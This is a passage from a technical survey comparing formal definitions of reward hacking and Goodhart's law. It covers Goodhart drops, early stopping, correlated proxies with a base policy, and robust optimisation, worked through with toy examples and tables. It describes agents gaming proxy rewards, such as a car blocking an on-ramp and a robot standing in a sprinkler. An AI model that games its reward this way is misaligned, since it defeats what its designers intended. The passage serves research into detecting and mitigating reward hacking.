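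Karwowski and colleagues call the effect "pervasive" in a section heading and say in the introduction that it occurs "with high probability". Both descriptions are hard to reconcile with their finding that four cases out of five showed no drop. Elsewhere they call the effect "common (albeit not universal)", which is fairer. The share of cases with a drop also depends on the design of the grid, and would have been lower with more proxies close to the true reward and higher with none. Because the rewards were random, this share isn't an estimate of how often human-designed proxies will fail.

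The 19.3 percent includes drops of any size, and most were small. In follow-up simulations on random MDPs, the average drop was around 1 to 3 percent of the range of true returns, based on the fitted lines. The projected angle predicted the size of the drop better than the other factors tested, but it explained only about 8 percent of the variation. The peak tended to come later with closer proxies. Drops were slightly smaller for agents that discount the future heavily. The number of states had no detectable effect, which the paper gives as a reason to expect the problem in larger environments too. The paper calls the effect of the number of actions surprisingly significant, but the correlation was only −0.06.

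A run without a drop in true reward may still have gone badly. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a proxy that rewarded surface features such as citations and legalese. Over about 15,000 reward calls, the smoothed proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed flat near zero. The paper describes this as Goodhart's law, which fits Strathern's wording. But the true reward never rose to a peak, so the drop height would be close to zero.

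### When to stop

If the true reward falls only after a bend, stopping at that bend avoids the drop. The designer doesn't know the true reward, so Karwowski and colleagues assume an upper limit θ on its angle to the proxy. Any reward within an angle θ of the proxy could then be the true one.

Take a step from policy A to policy B. By Theorem 1, some candidate reward falls on this step if and only if

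[J₁(B) − J₁(A)] / ‖η(B) − η(A)‖ < sin(θ) × ‖MR₁‖

The left side is the slope of the step, or the gain in proxy return per unit of distance between the occupancy measures. On the right, ‖MR₁‖ is the length of the proxy's projected arrow, which is also the steepest slope possible. To see why this works, let α now be the angle between the step and the proxy. The slope is then ‖MR₁‖ times cos α. A candidate falls if it is more than 90 degrees from the step, and candidates extend up to θ beyond the proxy, so one of them falls exactly when α + θ exceeds 90 degrees. This is the same as cos α < sin θ. (The theorem allows θ up to 180 degrees, but the formula only makes sense up to 90.)

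Corollary 1 turns this into a rule for stopping at the first policy whose next step has a slope below sin(θ) × ‖MR₁‖. Because the slope never increases under steepest ascent, every step before that point was safe for all the candidates. The paper's pseudocode reverses the corollary's correct inequality, so it would continue when the slope is too low and stop when it is high enough.

The corollary also states that the rule picks the policy with the best worst-case true return on the path. This seems to need a qualification, since the candidate whose return would fall next is not always the one with the lowest return. If the lowest return would rise, continuing could improve the worst case.

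In the two-state example, the farther proxy's slope along the edge is only about 14 percent of its maximum. With θ set to 40 degrees, the threshold is 64 percent, so the rule stops training as soon as it reaches the edge, which is where the true return peaks. For the nearer proxy, the slope is barely above the threshold when θ is set to the exact angle, so training continues. If the designer cautiously sets θ to 20 degrees, training stops at the edge with a true return of about 3.7, although continuing would have raised it to 4.2.

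### What stopping costs

Karwowski and colleagues applied the rule to the same grid of simulations and report that it prevented every drop. In 320 of the 30,400 cases, numerical problems left no usable result for the loss. The number of corners of the polytope grows exponentially with the number of states, so they couldn't compute steepest ascent exactly and approximated it with the entropy-regularised and Boltzmann policies. The choice between these two made little difference.

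The price was high, as the figures for lost true reward show.

| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 44% | 42–44% |
| Gridworld with a free path between corners | 41% | 36–37% |
| Gridworld, other rewards | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Tree | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Random MDP | 10% | 0.1% |

In every kind of environment, some runs lost nearly all of their true reward. Others gained from stopping, by as much as 62 percent in one case. The losses tended to be smaller when θ was small.

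In cases where a drop would otherwise have happened, the rule helped on average only when the drop was large. A line fitted to these cases gives a loss of 39 percent when the drop height is close to zero, and the loss disappears at a height of about 0.21. The fit is loose, but it suggests that someone facing a typical small drop would do better to accept it. The paper recommends the method when avoiding a drop is essential, which seems right.

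The paper also gives an upper limit on the true reward that can be lost by stopping training. The proof assumes that true reward has risen by cos θ for each unit of distance from the starting policy. This holds on the first, straight stretch of the training path but can fail after the path bends.

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* objects more generally that early stopping caps the gain without distinguishing a policy that earned its reward from one that hacked it. For example, with the nearer proxy and θ set to 20 degrees, the rule blocks an entirely genuine improvement because a candidate reward that is not the true reward would have fallen.

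An appendix describes a way to lose less true reward, assuming the designer can pay for better information about it, for example from experts. Training continues until the rule's stopping condition is met. The designer then gets a more accurate proxy, with a smaller angle θ, and resumes training. If θ can be brought as close to zero as necessary, this process ends at the best policy for the true reward. Using the rule to decide when to ask for more feedback is probably better than using it to end training for good.

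### Where the angle comes from

If θ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds, and the true reward can fall as far as it would with no stopping rule. If θ is too large, training stops earlier than it needs to. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the learning method and the amount of data, or directly from expert judgements of the true reward. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can tell before training when Goodhart's law will set in. The stopping rule doesn't depend on knowing this, but it requires a limit on the angle, which may be just as hard to know.

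When Karwowski and colleagues summarised the paper in a forum post in October 2023, John Wentworth objected that Goodhart's law is "about generalization, not approximation". If a proxy is always within ε of the true utility, the option that scores highest on the proxy has a true utility within 2ε of the best possible, because the proxy can overrate that option by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε. A proxy that is a good approximation everywhere is therefore fairly safe. In disasters such as the cobra bounty, the proxy stopped being even roughly right once people's behaviour changed. Wentworth complained that a limit on the angle assumes this won't happen.

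One of the paper's authors replied that the angle gives equal weight to every state and action, however rarely they come up. Two rewards can therefore agree closely on ordinary behaviour and still have a large angle between them, so the definition covers the cobra bounty. This answers the objection to the definition, but makes the stopping rule look less useful. Suppose there are 100 combinations of state and action, each with a reward of 1 or −1. The proxy matches the true reward on the 10 that ordinary behaviour visits, and agrees on half of the other 90, as it would by chance. Ignoring the projection, the cosine of the angle is 0.1, so the angle is about 84 degrees. The threshold is then over 99 percent of the steepest slope, and training has to stop at almost any bend. A designer who has checked the proxy only on ordinary behaviour has no grounds for assuming a smaller angle.

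Another reader thought that the rule would stop "so early as to be useless". In their example, an agent playing Mario gets a point for each step to the right. At first, moving right also makes it more likely to fall into a pit, so a reward for falling into pits rises along with the proxy. That reward falls once the agent learns to jump over the pit, so a rule that protects every such reward has to stop the agent before the first obstacle. A reply pointed out that a limit on the angle rules out rewards that are this strongly opposed to the proxy. But the person who replied admitted that how to get such a limit was "a pretty big question", and didn't think highly of any of the existing ideas.

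A third concern was that the resulting policies would be quite random. The path meets a face only when the probability of an action reaches zero, so an agent that stops early still gives most of its actions a nonzero probability. In the two-state example, the agent trained on the farther proxy stops when it still chooses action a about two thirds of the time in state 1 and action b otherwise. Its expected true return has not fallen, but individual runs can still go badly.

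One commenter liked the occupancy-measure approach but thought that reinforcement learning on language models, the systems people worry about most, was probably "extremely dissimilar" to climbing straight across the polytope. Practical algorithms adjust the parameters of a neural network, and a small change to them can move the occupancy measure in a very different direction from steepest ascent. Gao and colleagues found the same hill-shaped curve in language models, but it may have a different cause.

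### Training for the worst case

A designer can also search all policies for the one with the best worst-case return, rather than choose a stopping point on one path. Proposition 4 gives an objective for this, again assuming a limit θ on the angle. The objective is the proxy return minus a penalty for the part of the occupancy measure that points away from the proxy. The penalty is proportional to tan θ, so it is small for a trusted proxy and grows without bound as θ approaches 90 degrees. Any local maximum of the objective over the polytope is also a global maximum.

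*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a similar worst-case approach, but replaces the limit on the angle with a correlation between the proxy and the true reward. Because occupancy measures are hard to compute in large environments, it trains a classifier to estimate how often the current policy takes each action in each state, relative to a reference policy. The algorithm uses these ratios to construct the worst reward that is still consistent with the correlation, trains the policy on that reward, and repeats. Since the ratios are relative to the reference policy, states that the reference policy rarely visits no longer count as much as ordinary ones.

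## Correlated proxies and the base policy

The angle between two rewards counts rare situations as much as common ones, but designers usually choose a proxy because it works in ordinary situations. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) defines reward hacking relative to ordinary behaviour.

### Two demands and two definitions

"Correlated Proxies: A New Definition and Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking" sets two requirements for a definition of reward hacking. First, the definition should separate reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the goal. Training an agent on the true reward multiplied by −1 will lower the true reward, but this arguably isn't reward hacking, because the negated reward was never a reasonable proxy. Second, the definition should state how bad an outcome has to be to count. A language model trained on a learned reward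 may end up writing nonsense, which clearly counts, or text that is only mediocre, which may not.

Laidlaw and colleagues meet both requirements with a *base policy*. The base policy is the behaviour the designer had in mind if the reward is hand-written, or the policy that produced the examples people rated if the reward is learned.

By Definition 4.1, a reward is an *r-correlated proxy* if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the base policy visits. These are weighted by the base policy's occupancy measure, normalized to sum to 1. The two rewards can differ by any amount on states and actions the base policy never visits. A learned reward meets the definition with r at least 1 − ε if its mean squared error under the same weighting is at most ε times the true reward's variance, where ε is below 1.

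By Definition 4.2, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. The proxy is *hackable* if this happens for some policy that is optimal for it:

J(π, true) < J(base, true) for some π that maximises J(π, proxy)

In the paper's traffic example, a few self-driving cars share a highway and an on-ramp with human drivers. The true reward increases as people spend less time commuting, and the proxy is the average speed of all vehicles. In ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But a car trained on the proxy stops on the on-ramp and blocks everyone behind it. This raises the average speed by keeping highway traffic flowing freely, but the blocked drivers never arrive.

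The definition only partly meets the first demand, because it accepts any positive r. A reward made of random numbers would therefore count as a proxy about half the time.

### Were the earlier definitions too strict?

Some earlier work assumed that the proxy and the true reward never differ by more than a constant. Laidlaw and colleagues reject this assumption because the gap can be arbitrarily large in realistic cases, as it is for the drivers stuck on the on-ramp. They also object to Skalse and colleagues' definition because it requires an unhackable proxy to be equivalent to the true reward "up to scaling", which hardly any real proxy is.

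Over the set of all stochastic policies, a nontrivial proxy is unhackable only if its return is a positive multiple of the true return, plus a constant. This condition need not hold for smaller sets of policies. For example, a cleaning robot's proxy that leaves out the kitchen isn't a multiple of the true reward, but it is unhackable as long as the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms. Skalse and colleagues were trying to identify which proxies can never mislead, not which ones are reasonable.

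The statement is also false of reward functions, since two rewards can look different and still give every policy the same return. Definition 4.1 can therefore exclude a perfect proxy. Suppose that in the two-state boat race the true reward is 1 for staying in the Lagoon and 0 otherwise. Take a proxy that gives 2 for moving to the Lagoon, −1 for staying there, −4 for moving back and 0 for staying on the Track. A boat that moves to the Lagoon and circles there earns 2 on the first step and then loses 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 1, for a proxy return of 1, which is also its true return. The returns match for every other policy too. But if the base policy is the coin policy, the correlation between the two rewards is −0.76, so Definition 4.1 excludes this proxy. The correlation compares rewards one step at a time, so it doesn't capture how the reward for moving to the Lagoon offsets the later losses.

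The new definition is more lenient mainly because it compares the proxy's optimal policy with only one other policy, the base policy. If the optimal policy has a lower true return than the base policy, the proxy and the true reward are also a hackable pair in the older sense, unless the base policy is also optimal for the proxy, but the reverse doesn't hold. True reward can fall far from its peak during training without this being reward hacking under Definition 4.2, as long as it ends no lower than the base policy's.

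### A lower bound on the true gain

The paper's main theorem limits how much of a gain in the proxy can be spurious. Gains are measured from the base policy, in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. For any policy that only does things the base policy sometimes does,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here χ² is the *chi-squared divergence* between the two occupancy measures. It is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the squared difference in occupancy divided by the base policy's occupancy.

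The proof splits the proxy, in standard units, into r times the true reward and a remainder. Under the base policy, the remainder has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, switching to another policy can change that mean by at most √((1 − r²) × χ²). Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

Suppose r is 0.8 and χ² is 0.25. At most 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 standard deviations of the proxy gain are spurious. If the proxy gain is 0.4 standard deviations, the true gain is at least (0.4 − 0.3)/0.8 = 0.125 standard deviations.

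The same inequality limits the proxy gain to √χ², which is 0.5 here. A policy is therefore guaranteed to be an improvement only if its proxy gain is more than a fraction √(1 − r²) of the largest possible at that distance from the base policy. This fraction is 60 percent when r = 0.8 and 95 percent when r = 0.3.

The theorem suggests training on the proxy return minus λ√χ², where λ is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation. The penalty is zero for the base policy, so any policy that maximises this objective has a true return at least as high as the base policy's, though possibly no higher. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an MDP in which some policy improves on the base policy in both rewards, but the theorem's lower bound is never above zero. They also construct an MDP in which maximising the bound gives the best possible policy.

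### Why penalise occupancies

Developers who train language models on human feedback usually subtract a different penalty, the *KL divergence* between the new and old probabilities of each action. This is the average, under the new policy, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. The theorem suggests two changes to this penalty.

One option is to replace KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster when the new policy does something the base policy rarely does. Suppose the new policy does something one time in ten that the base policy does one time in a thousand. The KL divergence is 0.37 and the chi-squared divergence is 9.8. If the base policy does it only one time in a million, KL rises to 1.06, but chi-squared rises to about 10,000.

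The other change is to compare occupancy measures instead of actions, since a small change in actions can add up to a large change in where the agent spends its time. The paper proves that almost no penalty based on actions alone can guarantee an improvement, however it is scaled. In the counterexample, the agent can move from a good state to a bad one, where it then stays, and the proxy reward is higher in the bad state. With γ at 0.99, the base policy leaves the good state with a probability of 1 percent at each step. A policy that leaves with a probability of 2 percent has a KL divergence from the base policy of only 0.004 in the good state, but spends a third less discounted time there.

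For a language model that gives one response to one prompt, the two kinds of penalty are the same, so only the switch to chi-squared matters. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the penalties to differ when developers train models on multi-turn conversations or tool use.

### Results in five environments

They tested this in five environments:

- **Traffic**: the on-ramp case. The base policy imitates a standard model of human driving.
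- **Pandemic**: the agent sets lockdown levels, and the proxy omits their political cost. The base policy imitates a mixture of hand-written and real government strategies.
- **Glucose**: the agent gives insulin to a simulated diabetes patient. The true reward measures health risk, while the proxy puts the cost of insulin first. The base policy imitates a standard controller.
- **Chatbot**: the proxy is a small learned reward model with 70 million parameters, and one with 8 billion stands in for the true reward. The base policy is the language model before reinforcement learning.
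- **Tomatoes**: a robot waters tomatoes on a grid, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. The base policy is a good policy with 10 percent random actions.

The proxy correlated positively with the true reward under the base policy in every case. The table gives the median true return (higher is better) over five runs, using the penalty strength that worked best.

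| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancies | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −10.7 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.9 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.9 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 8.5 |

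With no penalty, all five policies did far worse than the base policy, so the definition matches cases that people already called reward hacking. The occupancy penalty did clearly better than the usual one in the pandemic, glucose and tomato environments. The choice between chi-squared and KL mattered less, and in the pandemic environment KL on occupancies did slightly better, at −10.2. For the chatbot the gains were small. With another language model as judge, the chi-squared version beat the base policy 52.8 percent of the time and the KL version beat it 51.5 percent of the time, but one of the five KL runs won only 11.9 percent of the time.

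The researchers used the true reward to choose the penalty strength for these figures. A real designer can't do that, so it matters how many strengths work. For the chatbot, chi-squared beat the base policy at five of the nine strengths tested and KL at two. For glucose, chi-squared on states and actions beat the base policy at only three of seven. One of the failures was at the strongest penalty, where the theorem rules out reward hacking whatever r is. The true return there was −113 thousand, well below the base policy's −72.6 thousand. Either training didn't find the best policy for the objective, or the neural network estimated the occupancy ratios inaccurately.

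### The verdict depends on the base policy

One objection to this definition is that whether an agent counts as reward hacking depends on the choice of base policy. In the pandemic environment, the policy with a true return of −10.7 does better than the base policy, which gets −12.3, so it isn't hacking. If the base policy were instead the one trained on the true reward, which gets −2.65, the same policy would count as hacking, provided the proxy was still correlated with the true reward under that base policy. A base policy that acts at random has such a low true return that few policies would do worse.

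The base policy also determines what counts as a proxy. If human drivers already blocked on-ramps often enough, higher average speed would correlate with longer commutes. Average speed would then no longer be a correlated proxy, and a car that stopped on the ramp to raise it wouldn't be reward hacking by this definition.

Laidlaw and colleagues defend the threshold on the practical grounds that a designer may be better off using the base policy if optimising the proxy gives less true reward. This argument is good when people could deploy the base policy, as with an existing insulin controller, but weaker when the base policy is only behaviour that a designer imagined while writing a reward. With learned rewards, the designer has less freedom to choose the base policy, since whoever collected the data has already fixed it. The experiments use one base policy per environment, so they don't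 show how much the results would change with another.

The threshold also doesn't distinguish degrees of hacking. Pandemic policies at −12.4 and −29.6 both count as hacking, though only the second is a disaster. These limits don't make the definition useless, but a claim that a proxy is hackable in this sense is incomplete without a stated base policy.

### Repairing the proxy

A poor base policy also creates a practical problem, because a strong penalty keeps the agent close to it and a weak one lets the agent exploit the proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proposes correcting the proxy instead. The method trains a policy on the proxy, then asks people to compare its runs with those of a reference policy, which serves as the base policy. A neural network learns a correction to add to the proxy, and the process repeats. The correction stays close to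 zero when the proxy already ranks two runs as people do, and otherwise tends to lower the reward of the worse run.

Under strong assumptions, once two rounds in a row produce the same policy, that policy's true return is at least as high as the reference policy's. The repaired proxy is then not hackable under Definition 4.2. The argument is that the policy is optimal for the repaired proxy, so the proxy ranks all of the policy's runs at least as high as any reference run. If the repaired proxy matches every human comparison, people rank the runs that way too. The argument also requires people to compare every possible pair of runs without error, and to judge the quality of the decisions rather than the rewards collected.

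The experiments used simulated comparisons, based on the true reward, in four of the same environments (all but the chatbot). Most of these environments had weaker reference policies than before. Policies trained on the repaired proxies beat the reference policy in all four, and matched or beat every alternative tested, including divergence penalties. The repair took a lot of feedback, from 361 comparisons per round in traffic to 6,241 in the pandemic environment. The method still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy was a randomly initialised network, so a reference policy that is useless as a threshold can still be useful as a contrast. The repair wasn't always permanent, since training for longer on the repaired glucose reward eventually made the results worse.

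### Preparing for every correlated reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* leaves the proxy alone and trains the agent for the worst true reward that has correlation r with it. In the same units as before, the true gain in that worst case is

r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

In the earlier example this is 0.32 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.14, compared with the older bound of 0.125. The new formula is exact, so it is never lower than the older one. But both are positive in the same cases, when the proxy gain exceeds √((1 − r²) × χ²), so the exact formula doesn't add any policies to those guaranteed to be improvements. It changes the size of the guaranteed gain and which policy comes out best.

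The new method improved the measured worst case over the occupancy penalty, from about −19,600 standard deviations to −268 in the traffic environment and from about −5.3 million to −63 in the pandemic environment. The method was meant to maximise the worst case, but the reference policy scores exactly 0 on this measure, so leaving that policy unchanged would have scored better.

On the true reward, the occupancy penalty did better in the traffic, tomato and chatbot environments, and the new method did better in the other two. In the pandemic environment, the rerun of the occupancy penalty ended at −12.8, below the reference policy's −12.0, which is reward hacking by the definition that inspired the penalty.

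A variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. This rules out the strangest candidates for the true reward, and the worst case becomes a gain of 0.20 in the traffic environment and 0.65 in the pandemic environment. The protection is weakest when the designer has left a feature out of the proxy. When the candidates can also include the missing features, commuting time in traffic and political cost in the pandemic, the worst case falls to −0.12 and −0.17.

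Both methods need a value for r, which nobody knows. The robust method lets users choose one without access to the true reward, by trying several values and keeping the one with the best worst case. In traffic this gave 0.3, which was fortunate because only 0.3 and 0.4, of the nine values tried, gave a higher true return than the reference policy. The paper also suggests measuring the true reward on a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. With 100 independent measurements and a sample correlation of 0.5, the usual 95 percent interval for r would still be wide, from 0.34 to 0.63.

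## The same small cases judged by each definition

Hackable pairs, the Goodhart drop and the base-policy test come from separate papers that use different examples, so it is hard to see where they disagree. Applying all three to the same invented case, small enough to work out by hand, makes the comparison easier.

### Three options and one unknown number

An agent chooses once between options A, B and C. The proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and the true rewards are 0, 2 and c. C has the highest proxy reward, and c determines how bad a choice it is. The base policy picks each option with probability 1/3.

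Training follows the Boltzmann policies that Karwowski and colleagues use. Here they choose A, B and C in the proportions 1 : x : x², where x = e^(1/α). (In a one-step choice, the entropy method gives exactly the same policies.) At x = 1 the agent chooses at random, like the base policy, and as x grows it chooses C more and more often. The true return is

(2x + cx²) / (1 + x + x²)

For c between 0 and 2, this rises to a peak at x = [c + √(c² − 2c + 4)] / (2 − c) and then falls towards c.

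| Case | Correlation | True return at start | Peak | End | Normalised drop height | Hackable pair? | Hacking against the base policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.18 | Yes | Yes |
| c = 1.2 | 0.60 | 1.07 | 1.30 | 1.2 | 0.05 | Yes | No |
| c = 1.9 | 0.84 | 1.30 | 1.901 | 1.9 | 0.0006 | Yes | No |
| c = 3 | 0.98 | 1.67 | 3 | 3 | 0 | Yes, if the agent can randomise | No |
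| Proxy is minus the true reward (c = 0.5) | −1 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.42 | Yes | Not a proxy |

With c = 0.5, there is a problem under all three definitions. The pair is hackable because the proxy ranks C above B and the true reward ranks B above C. The true return peaks at x = 1.54, when the agent still picks A 20 percent of the time, and ends well below the base policy's 0.83.

Even here, the true return starts falling before reward hacking begins. It peaks at x = 1.54 but stays above the base policy's until x passes 2.5, when the agent picks C 64 percent of the time. An agent that stops training at x = 2 has a true return of 0.86, which is below the peak, but it isn't reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

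### Where the definitions part

With c = 1.2, the fully trained agent ends about 0.1 below its peak but still does better than the base policy, so there is a Goodhart drop but no reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem guarantees this improvement over the base policy. With a correlation of 0.60, it implies a true gain of at least 0.15 standard deviations from full optimisation, and the actual gain is 0.16.

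Which definition is more useful depends on what the designer can do. A designer who has to choose between the base policy and the fully trained agent should choose the trained agent, but one who can stop training at any point and knows where the peak is should stop at x = 3.7.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses a stricter threshold, under which a proxy is misspecified if its best policy has a lower true return than the best possible policy. The best possible policy here always chooses B and has a true return of 2, so the proxy is misspecified at both c = 1.2 and c = 1.9.

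With c = 1.9, the drop is about 0.001, too small to notice in practice, yet the pair is just as hackable as with c = 0.5. Bhamidipaty and colleagues call this kind of safety ordinal rather than cardinal, meaning only the order of the policies matters.

Skalse and colleagues suggested counting only reversals that lower the true return by more than some ε. This works well if the agent has to pick a single option, because choosing C over B loses only 0.1, but less well if the agent can randomise. A policy that picks A 49 percent of the time and C 51 percent has a proxy return of 1.02, slightly above B's, but a true return of 0.97, less than half of B's. The near miss therefore contains a reversal that loses more than 1, although Boltzmann training never produces either this policy or the one that always picks B.

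With c = 3, both rewards rank the three options in the same order, but the same mixture still makes the pair hackable. The mixture's true return is 1.53, still below B's 2. Over all stochastic policies, the pair is unhackable only at c = 4, where the true reward is exactly twice the proxy.

As c falls from 4, the pair becomes hackable immediately, a Goodhart drop appears below 2, and reward hacking against the base policy appears below 1. The correlations at c = 4, 2 and 1 are 1, 0.87 and 0.5. Because the base policy is uniform, the correlation is also the cosine of the projected angle between the two rewards, so the angles are 0, 30 and 60 degrees.

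If the proxy values changed but still ranked C above B and B above A, the first cut-off would move but the other two would not, because training would still end at always choosing C. That policy is worse than always choosing B when c is below 2, and worse than the base policy when c is below 1. The cut-off at 1 depends on the base policy. If the base policy picked A 80 percent of the time and B and C 10 percent each, its true return with c = 0.5 would be 0.25. Always choosing C would then improve on the base policy, and the proxy would still correlate with the true reward.

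### Same start, same end, different route

The drop depends on something the other two definitions ignore, which is how training gets from the base policy to always choosing C. Three routes with c = 1.2 give three different answers:

- Boltzmann training takes the true return from 1.07 up to 1.30 and down to 1.2.
- Steepest ascent first moves probability from A to C and leaves B at one third. Once A has run out, it moves probability from B to C. The true return goes from 1.07 to 1.47 and then down to 1.2, so the drop is nearly three times as large.
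- A trainer could also mix the base policy with "always choose C" in steadily changing proportions. The true return then rises in a straight line from 1.07 to 1.2 and never drops.

The proxy return rises throughout all three routes, so it makes little sense to ask whether a pair of rewards has a Goodhart drop without naming a training method.

The first two routes also differ in why the true return falls. Under steepest ascent, it falls after the path hits an edge, as in Karwowski and colleagues' explanation. The Boltzmann path curves gradually and never reaches an edge, because every option keeps some probability, but the true return still falls.

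### A proxy that is minus the true reward

Suppose the true rewards are 0, 2 and 0.5 and the proxy rewards are 0, −2 and −0.5. Training now moves the agent towards A, and the true return falls from the base policy's 0.83 to 0. The pair is hackable because the proxy reverses every strict ranking. Despite the drop, this isn't reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because a reward with a correlation of −1 with the true reward doesn't count as a proxy.

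The Goodhart drop is harder to apply because its formula and its verbal description disagree here. The highest true return on the path is at the start, so the formula gives a height of 0.83 divided by the range of 2, or 0.42. This is the largest drop in the table and more than twice the height with c = 0.5. But Karwowski and colleagues' verbal description requires the two rewards to be correlated at first. In this case they are anti-correlated throughout, so the drop doesn't qualify under that description.

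The verbal description is closer to the base-policy definition than it may look. Under Boltzmann training in a one-step choice, the slope of the true return with respect to 1/α equals the covariance of the two rewards under the current policy. With a uniform base policy, an initial rise and a positive correlation are therefore the same condition. (In the main example, both hold exactly when c is above 0.)

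An appendix to the paper lists four other measures of the drop, each of which combines the stretches before and after the peak. Two use areas under the curve and give zero here, because there is no stretch before the peak. The other two need a correlation or a fitted line over that missing stretch, so they are strictly undefined here. Karwowski and colleagues chose the height because it is the simplest measure and all five agreed closely in their tests. However, those tests covered only cases where the drop came at a pressure above 0.3, which leaves out a fall from the start.

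This may have affected their estimate that 19.3 percent of cases show a drop, because they counted every case with a non-zero drop height. Their most distant proxies were random rewards at roughly a right angle to the true reward, and some were probably at a wider angle. It is unclear how many of the drops were falls from the start, but requiring the peak to be higher than the starting value would exclude them.

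### Why the incomplete-objective model gives no answer

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model doesn't apply to any of these cases, because it needs a list of attributes and the example has none. One could try to supply two attributes. The mentioned one would be whatever the proxy counts, with values 0, 1 and 2, and the unmentioned one would be the rest of the true reward, with values 0, 1 and c − 2. With c = 0.5, option C would have 2 of the first attribute and −1.5 of the second.

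But in the model, lowering an attribute always leads to another feasible state until the attribute reaches its floor, so an agent at C could lower the unmentioned attribute below −1.5. The true reward it would lose depends on the floor, which the three separate options don't determine. The model's main theorem describes what happens as that floor is lowered without limit. In the three-option example with c of 0 or more, the worst possible true return is 0 and the best is at least 2, regardless of any assumption about floors.

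The model also rules out minus the true reward as a proxy, because a proxy must rise with every attribute it mentions and minus the true reward falls with every attribute.

The comparison is easier in the other direction. In the recommender example, with the starting point used earlier, true utility rose and then fell below its starting value while proxy utility kept rising, so the path has a drop and the two utilities rank some pairs of states in opposite order. The base-policy definition would still need a distribution of ordinary behaviour, because a correlation can't be computed from a single starting state.

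### What the definitions distinguish

| Definition | What it compares | Harm | Size of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackable pair | Any two policies | Possible | Ignored |
| Goodhart drop | The peak and the end of one training path | Actual, on that path | Measured, as a share of the range |
| Hacking against a base policy | An optimised policy and the base policy | Actual, for that policy | Ignored once below the threshold |
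| u-costly optimisation | Where the agent ends up and a chosen level u | Certain, on every route | Unlimited as a floor sinks |

The definitions differ in whether they require actual or only possible harm, whether they use a ranking, a path or a threshold, and whether the loss has a limit. These differences are partly independent. For example, the base-policy test and u-costly optimisation both use a threshold, but only u-costly optimisation allows it to be arbitrarily low.

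Marklund and colleagues use their no-agent baseline value as a threshold and also measure how far performance falls below it. They define an *orthogonal value* as the true return of a very simple course of events unrelated to what people want. Performance is η-catastrophic if it has fallen at least a fraction η of the way from the baseline value to the orthogonal value. In their gridworld example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a return of 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic. A robot that knocks over a vase falls only slightly below the baseline value.

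Using their threshold can also give a different result from comparing with the base policy. In the three-option example, if option A stands for what happens without an agent, the baseline value is 0. Always choosing C with c = 0.5 is then beneficial by their threshold, but it counts as reward hacking relative to a base policy that chooses at random.

### The same numbers from four mechanisms

None of these distinctions is one of Garrabrant's categories. To see this, suppose a head teacher is choosing between three tutoring programmes. The proxy is the gain in test scores in a pilot, and the true reward is how much the pupils learned. The numbers are those of the case c = 0.5, so programme C has the largest gain in scores but teaches much less than B. There are at least four ways this could have happened:

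- The pupils in programme C guessed luckily (regressional).
- Programme C has far longer hours than any programme in which scores had tracked learning, and exhausted pupils crammed for the test and forgot nearly everything (extremal).
- The head teacher had the pupils in programme C practise the exact test questions (causal).
- The company that sells programme C wanted the contract and leaked the questions (adversarial).

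The proxy rewards, true rewards, base policy and training method are the same in all four stories, so every definition gives the same answer in each. Nobody could work out the mechanism from that answer. Conversely, luck alone could produce c = 0.5, 1.2 or 1.9, and the definitions treat those cases differently.

The base-policy definition does not correspond to the extremal category, although it describes a correlation that holds in ordinary behaviour and fails under optimisation. The base policy here picks C as often as A or B, so C is not an unusual option, yet with c = 0.5 choosing it still counts as reward hacking. Manheim and Garrabrant sort failures by what breaks the relationship between the goal and the metric, whereas the formal definitions take both rewards as given and describe what happens when an agent pursues one of them.

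## What the papers cite the categories for

The formal definitions divide failures differently from Garrabrant's categories, but the categories may still have influenced them. Citations are the most direct evidence of any influence. Each of the four papers with the main definitions cites Manheim and Garrabrant in a sentence or two, and none of those sentences names a category.

| Paper | Venue | Place of the citation | What the citation does | Category named or used? |
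|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | NeurIPS 2020 | Related work | Credits the taxonomy paper with four mechanisms | No |
| Skalse and colleagues, early version | ICML 2022 workshop | Discussion | Gives a source for Goodhart's law | No |
| Skalse and colleagues, full version | NeurIPS 2022 | Related work | Credits the taxonomy paper with four mechanisms | No |
| | | Discussion | Gives a source for Goodhart's law | No |
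| Karwowski and colleagues | ICLR 2024 | Related work | Gives an example of later work on the law | No |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | ICLR 2025 | Related work | Includes it in a list of six theoretical works | No |

### The citing sentences

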